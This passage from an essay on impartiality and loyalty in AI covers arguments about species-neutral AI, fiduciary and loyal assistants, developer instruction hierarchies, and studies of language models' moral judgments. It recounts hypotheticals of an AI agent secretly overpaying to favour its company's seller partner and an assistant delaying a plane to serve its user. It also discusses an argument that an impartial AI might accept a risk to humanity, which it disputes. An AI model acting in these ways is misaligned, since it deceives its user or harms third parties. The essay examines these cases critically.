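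His argument about possible beings is harder to accept. Future machines or other creatures might have lives at least as good as ours, and an AI devoted to humans might never let them exist. We can wrong a hen by keeping her in a cage, but many philosophers doubt that we can wrong a creature by failing to create it.

Singer takes a similar position on the value of the future. He argues that, from an impartial point of view, it would not in itself be a catastrophe if other conscious, intelligent life replaced humans. He judges the outcome by whether the machines would promote the well-being of every sentient being they met, including themselves.

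A partialist can object that people are permitted to side with their own species. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought a human who agreed to help them would be a kind of traitor. However, Kolodny's account doesn't obviously support him, since two strangers who share a species have no more history together than two strangers who share a race.

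Partialists have the simpler objection that a mother doesn't need a special bond with all of humanity to refuse to help build a machine that might kill her daughter. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the related point that most people just don't want themselves, their families or their friends to die. Daley's conclusion would require parents to accept a risk to their own children for the sake of other beings. People who would save their mothers from Godwin's fire will probably reject it, because it involves the same kind of choice on a much larger scale.

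Impartialists can also object to Daley's willingness to accept an existential threat, which needs more support than the claim that species doesn't matter. That claim doesn't commit anyone to maximizing the total benefit across all beings. A Kantian could hold that every person has a right not to be killed, and that hens and intelligent machines have rights too. An AI with those values would be species-neutral but no threat to humans.

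*If Anyone Builds It* endorses broad concern for beings other than humans but doesn't expect AIs to show it. This doesn't refute Daley, who is discussing a machine that really has impartial values, but it is a good reason not to take a fatal risk on the assumption that engineers will succeed in building one. Faunalytics' *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* raises the question of how a machine could learn what animals want. The machine might study behaviour that indicates their welfare, such as whether they like to forage and roam, but preferences can differ between species and between animals of the same species.

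### An assistant on its user's side

The AI systems people use every day mostly do more modest tasks, such as booking a flight or explaining a contract. People who hire a lawyer expect her to take their side, and several writers think users should be able to expect the same of an AI assistant.

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, call a system loyal to the degree that its designers have made it put users' interests first, minimise conflicts of interest and disclose any that remain. They worried about assistants that seem to work for the user while steering her towards whatever earns the company money. They argue that an AI could be even more loyal than a doctor or a lawyer, because it presumably has no salary or pride of its own to protect. So a lack of interests can suit an agent to loyalty as well as to impartiality.

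*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who asks an AI agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user is within her budget and may never know that she overpaid. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty, which legally requires an agent to act for the benefit of the principal, the person she represents. The law can punish a human agent who misbehaves but cannot fine software, so Riedl and Desai want developers to build loyalty into the systems themselves.

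The obvious danger is that a loyal assistant will treat everyone else badly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a man who accidentally agrees to dine with the secretary-general on his twentieth wedding anniversary. The man's assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. This may be legal, but it spoils the evening of everyone on board. Russell's remedy, as Aguirre and colleagues describe it, is to make the assistant a consequentialist.

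Aguirre and colleagues answer that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's values, and that most users wouldn't want to strand a planeload of people. They suggest letting users set how much weight the assistant gives other people's interests, above a required minimum, or having the assistant learn that weight from the user's decisions, within hard ethical limits. They admit that the assistant would still help people with bad values pursue those values.

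The required minimum is more important than this answer suggests. If the man in Russell's example were selfish, an assistant that copied his values would delay the plane. Only the limits would protect the passengers, and somebody has to choose those limits on behalf of people who aren't users. An impartial principle seems the natural way to do that. A loyal assistant with these limits resembles Herman's friend, who helps the people she loves but refuses to do wrong for them.

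### One assistant and several people

Many artificial systems serve more than one person. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) applies fiduciary law to them. A fiduciary must act with loyalty and care toward people who have entrusted something to her, as patients entrust their bodies to doctors. The law imposes these duties because patients and clients usually know less than the expert they rely on, and because no contract can spell out everything the expert should do.

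When a fiduciary has several beneficiaries whose interests conflict, the duty of loyalty gives rise to a duty of impartiality. For example, a trustee may manage a family's money for a widow who needs income now and a grandson who will inherit whatever is left. The trustee doesn't have to treat them equally. Benthall and Shekman explain that she only has to keep self-interest and favouritism out of how she balances their interests. She may spend more on the widow because the widow is ill, but not because she prefers the widow's company.

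A trustee's impartiality is close to Hooker's idea of applying a rule impartially. Loyalty and impartiality can also belong to the same job, since a trustee treats the widow and the grandson who benefit from a trust impartially but puts their interests ahead of those of the family next door.

A dispatch system that served both patients in the hospital drive would have such a duty. It could send the ambulance to the patient who would gain 11, but it couldn't favour a patient because their employer had paid for the software. A personal assistant owned by the driver's sister could properly try to get her the ambulance, provided it didn't exaggerate her symptoms. Designers have to decide whom either system serves before they can build it. Benthall and Shekman make this decision an early step in their procedure and note that it isn't technical. Gert said much the same about the group toward which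 a person is impartial.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI wants its models to meet the needs of users and developers without causing serious harm to users or anyone else, while the company pursues its mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit all of humanity. Because these aims can conflict, the Model Spec sets out a chain of command that determines whose instructions prevail.

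*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the order of priority in an earlier edition of the Model Spec. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer who has built a product on the model, the user's instructions, default guidelines, and finally untrusted text, such as a web page the model reads.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has roughly the same order, with Anthropic first, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. Under it, Claude should also keep caring about people who can't give it instructions. When Claude negotiates for a user, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent that party's interests.

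Both companies treat whose instructions a model follows and whose interests it considers as separate questions. A stranger can't tell the model what to do, but the model still mustn't seriously harm him. This resembles Gert's view that morality requires us to be impartial about not harming people but leaves us fairly free to choose whom to help.

Neither arrangement gives users the full loyalty that Aguirre and colleagues wanted, since users rank below two companies. That ranking is sometimes harmless, as when a bank reasonably stops its chatbot from writing love poems. But a shop could also want its chatbot to recommend whatever has the highest profit margin. A customer who thought the chatbot was acting in her interest would then be making the same mistake as Riedl and Desai's buyer, so she needs at least to know whom it works for.

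### Loyalty that comes with the job

A barrister who first meets her client at nine in the morning can be completely loyal to him by ten without liking him. If she falls ill, a colleague can take over and will owe him the same loyalty. Her loyalty is *assigned*, meaning that it comes with the role and ends with it. The driver's attachment to her sister is different because a colleague can't take it over and an employer can't end it.

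An AI assistant is loyal to whichever user it is assigned. A company can run a million copies of one model for a million users, each copy on its own user's side, and two copies may bargain against each other over the price of a car. It would be alarming if the model were attached to one of those users. An assistant can therefore take its user's side without having a favourite the way a father or a friend does.

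The role also determines what an assistant ought to do for its user. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a lonely and depressed person tells a chatbot that he has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests he look elsewhere for help. This might be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it would be a serious failure for a mental health app. Earp and colleagues also stress that these relationships have layers, since the provider stands between the user and the chatbot and shapes what the chatbot does, whereas a human friend has no such provider.

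Fundamental impartialists can justify assigned loyalty more easily than they can justify love. Everyone may be better off if people have reliable representatives, just as they may be with defence lawyers, and no one has to pretend that one client matters more than another. This justification depends on most people having representatives of similar quality. If a landlord has a far better assistant than his tenant, or the tenant has none, the tenant is like the person without friends in Scheffler's distributive objection, except that a government could provide her with an assistant but can't provide people with friends.

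Assigned loyalty also leaves out what Stocker's patient wanted from Smith. An assistant that cheers up a sick man because he is its user would do the same for whoever had his account next. Most people won't mind this in software that books their flights, but they may mind a great deal if they thought the assistant was their friend.

### What models answer about helping strangers

Researchers have tested whether language models lean towards impartiality by giving them the questions that psychologists give people. For *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so the team wrote six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and collected ten answers to each statement under each version. They compared the models with a sample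 of 282 people, who had averaged 3.65 out of 7 for impartial beneficence.

Ten models scored significantly higher than the people. Google's small Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 6.14, and Mistral 7B averaged 5.58. Larger models tended to be closer to the human average. GPT-4 scored 3.64, almost exactly the human average, while Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.15) and Claude 3 Opus (3.13) scored significantly lower. One model's answers were too inconsistent to have a meaningful average. Most models' answers also rejected instrumental harm more firmly than people's did. To check the results, the team had GPT-4 draft new statements and kept 90 after three experts in utilitarianism assessed them. The nine models tested on these statements gave similar answers.

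These results don't show that language models in general are more impartial than people, since two of the most capable models tested were less impartial. All 15 models are also old by now. A model can also more easily agree that one must give up a leg to save a stranger, because it has no leg to lose, while a person who agrees has to think about losing her own.

### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines loyalty more directly. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, short descriptions of someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. They varied how serious the crime was, from a shove in a hallway to a beating that required hospital care, and whether the culprit was a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative of the witness. For each case they asked whether it is right to report the crime,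 whether people do report it, and whether the model would. Each model answered all 1,296 prompts three times.

On average, the models called reporting right more than 90 per cent of the time and said they would report about as often, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. When a witness's best friend had burgled a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right, because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but that people wouldn't report him, because of loyalty. The models supported reporting somewhat less when the culprit was closer to the witness, but closeness affected their predictions about people much more than their own decisions.

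The researchers worry that advice from such models could seem detached from how people live, and that giving loyalty so little weight reflects some cultures more than others. They also compared differently trained versions of one family of models, and the results suggest that training after the initial stage may contribute to the gap.

Another, more innocent explanation for the gap is that the parent in the prompts isn't the model's. The prompts describe "someone" who sees a crime by, say, "their parent", and then ask the model "Do you report it?" If the model answers as itself, it has no filial duty to weigh against the crime, and even a Confucian could agree that it should report. This doesn't explain the model's answers about whether reporting is right for the witness. Those answers do seem to give loyalty little weight, though many people would also want to report a relative who had put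 somebody in hospital.

We also don't know how accurate the predictions about people are. Human annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models ranked those cases much as the annotators did, with an average error of about 23 percentage points. But the annotators judged whether someone should report each crime, not whether people would.

### When the hostages are your family

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which a person could do some good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In another version, the hostages are "your family". Other versions spell out the good that breaking the rule would do, or describe the victims' suffering vividly. Sauter and Schirmer asked each question 60 times, varying its form and the order of the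 answers, and measured how much each change to the dilemma raised the chance that a model would choose to break the rule.

They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, for people and for each group of models.

| Who answered | A stranger becomes someone close | The benefits become explicit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.2 | 8.3 |
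| DeepSeek | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| OpenAI | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Anthropic | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Meta | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Mistral and models built on it | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen | 3.1 | 12.9 |

Personal ties influenced people more than explicit benefits did. The reverse was true of every group of models, though individual models varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded most to emotion and personal ties. The largest open models, two versions of DeepSeek, shifted by an average of 10.7 points when the victim became someone close, nearly as much as people did.

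The comparison is rough, partly because the averages for models come from 108 dilemmas and the human ones from only 20. Most of the participants were young Europeans, and they were told to follow their gut feeling, which may have made family ties count for more. The study also measured whether people and models would break a rule for someone close to them, not whether they would choose that person over a stranger. Someone who would refuse to kill a kidnapper for anybody could still drive her sister to hospital before a stranger.

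Sauter and Schirmer then compared the internal activity of a small Llama model on the original dilemmas with its activity on the altered ones, and used the difference to make personal ties count for more or less in its answers. This lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points. They suggest that a legal system might need less of this sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Unlike a sister's love as we usually think of it, a model's partiality may therefore be partly a setting that designers choose to suit its job.

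### Answers, conduct and who is right

A model's answers in a test may not predict its behaviour. In the tests, a model has to pick a number on a scale or one of two options, whereas a real assistant can ask a question or suggest a compromise, as Amy did when she proposed talking to the druggist. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions. A model might agree that people should care equally about everyone and then, as a shopping assistant, buy its user the last concert ticket without considering the other fans. This needn't be hypocrisy, since a barrister with the same opinion would still argue for her own client.

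Models can also answer moral questions differently in groups than alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in groups of two or three for six rounds. All six models they tested became more willing to approve of directly harming one person to benefit others, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Some also became more impartial, and approved of doing the most good even when it benefited strangers instead of familiar people. Someone who questions one copy of a model could therefore misjudge what a group of copies would decide.

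The newest models in any of these studies date from 2025, so later ones may answer differently. But newer results wouldn't settle the moral question either. If people's answers shift by 12 points when a stranger becomes a relative and models' answers shift by 6, that could mean that people favour their relatives too much or that the models favour relatives too little. Even perfect agreement would prove little, because models learn from what people write and which answers people prefer, so they may only have copied our mistakes.

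It also matters whether the model is making the decision itself or advising someone else. If it is deciding for itself, as the ambulance software does, it has no sister and no reason to act as if it had one. If the driver asks it for advice, it should take her sister into account even though it has no family, just as a doctor without children can tell parents that they ought to look after theirs. If partialists are right, an assistant may properly have no favourites of its own, but it would be giving the driver bad advice if it told her to have none.
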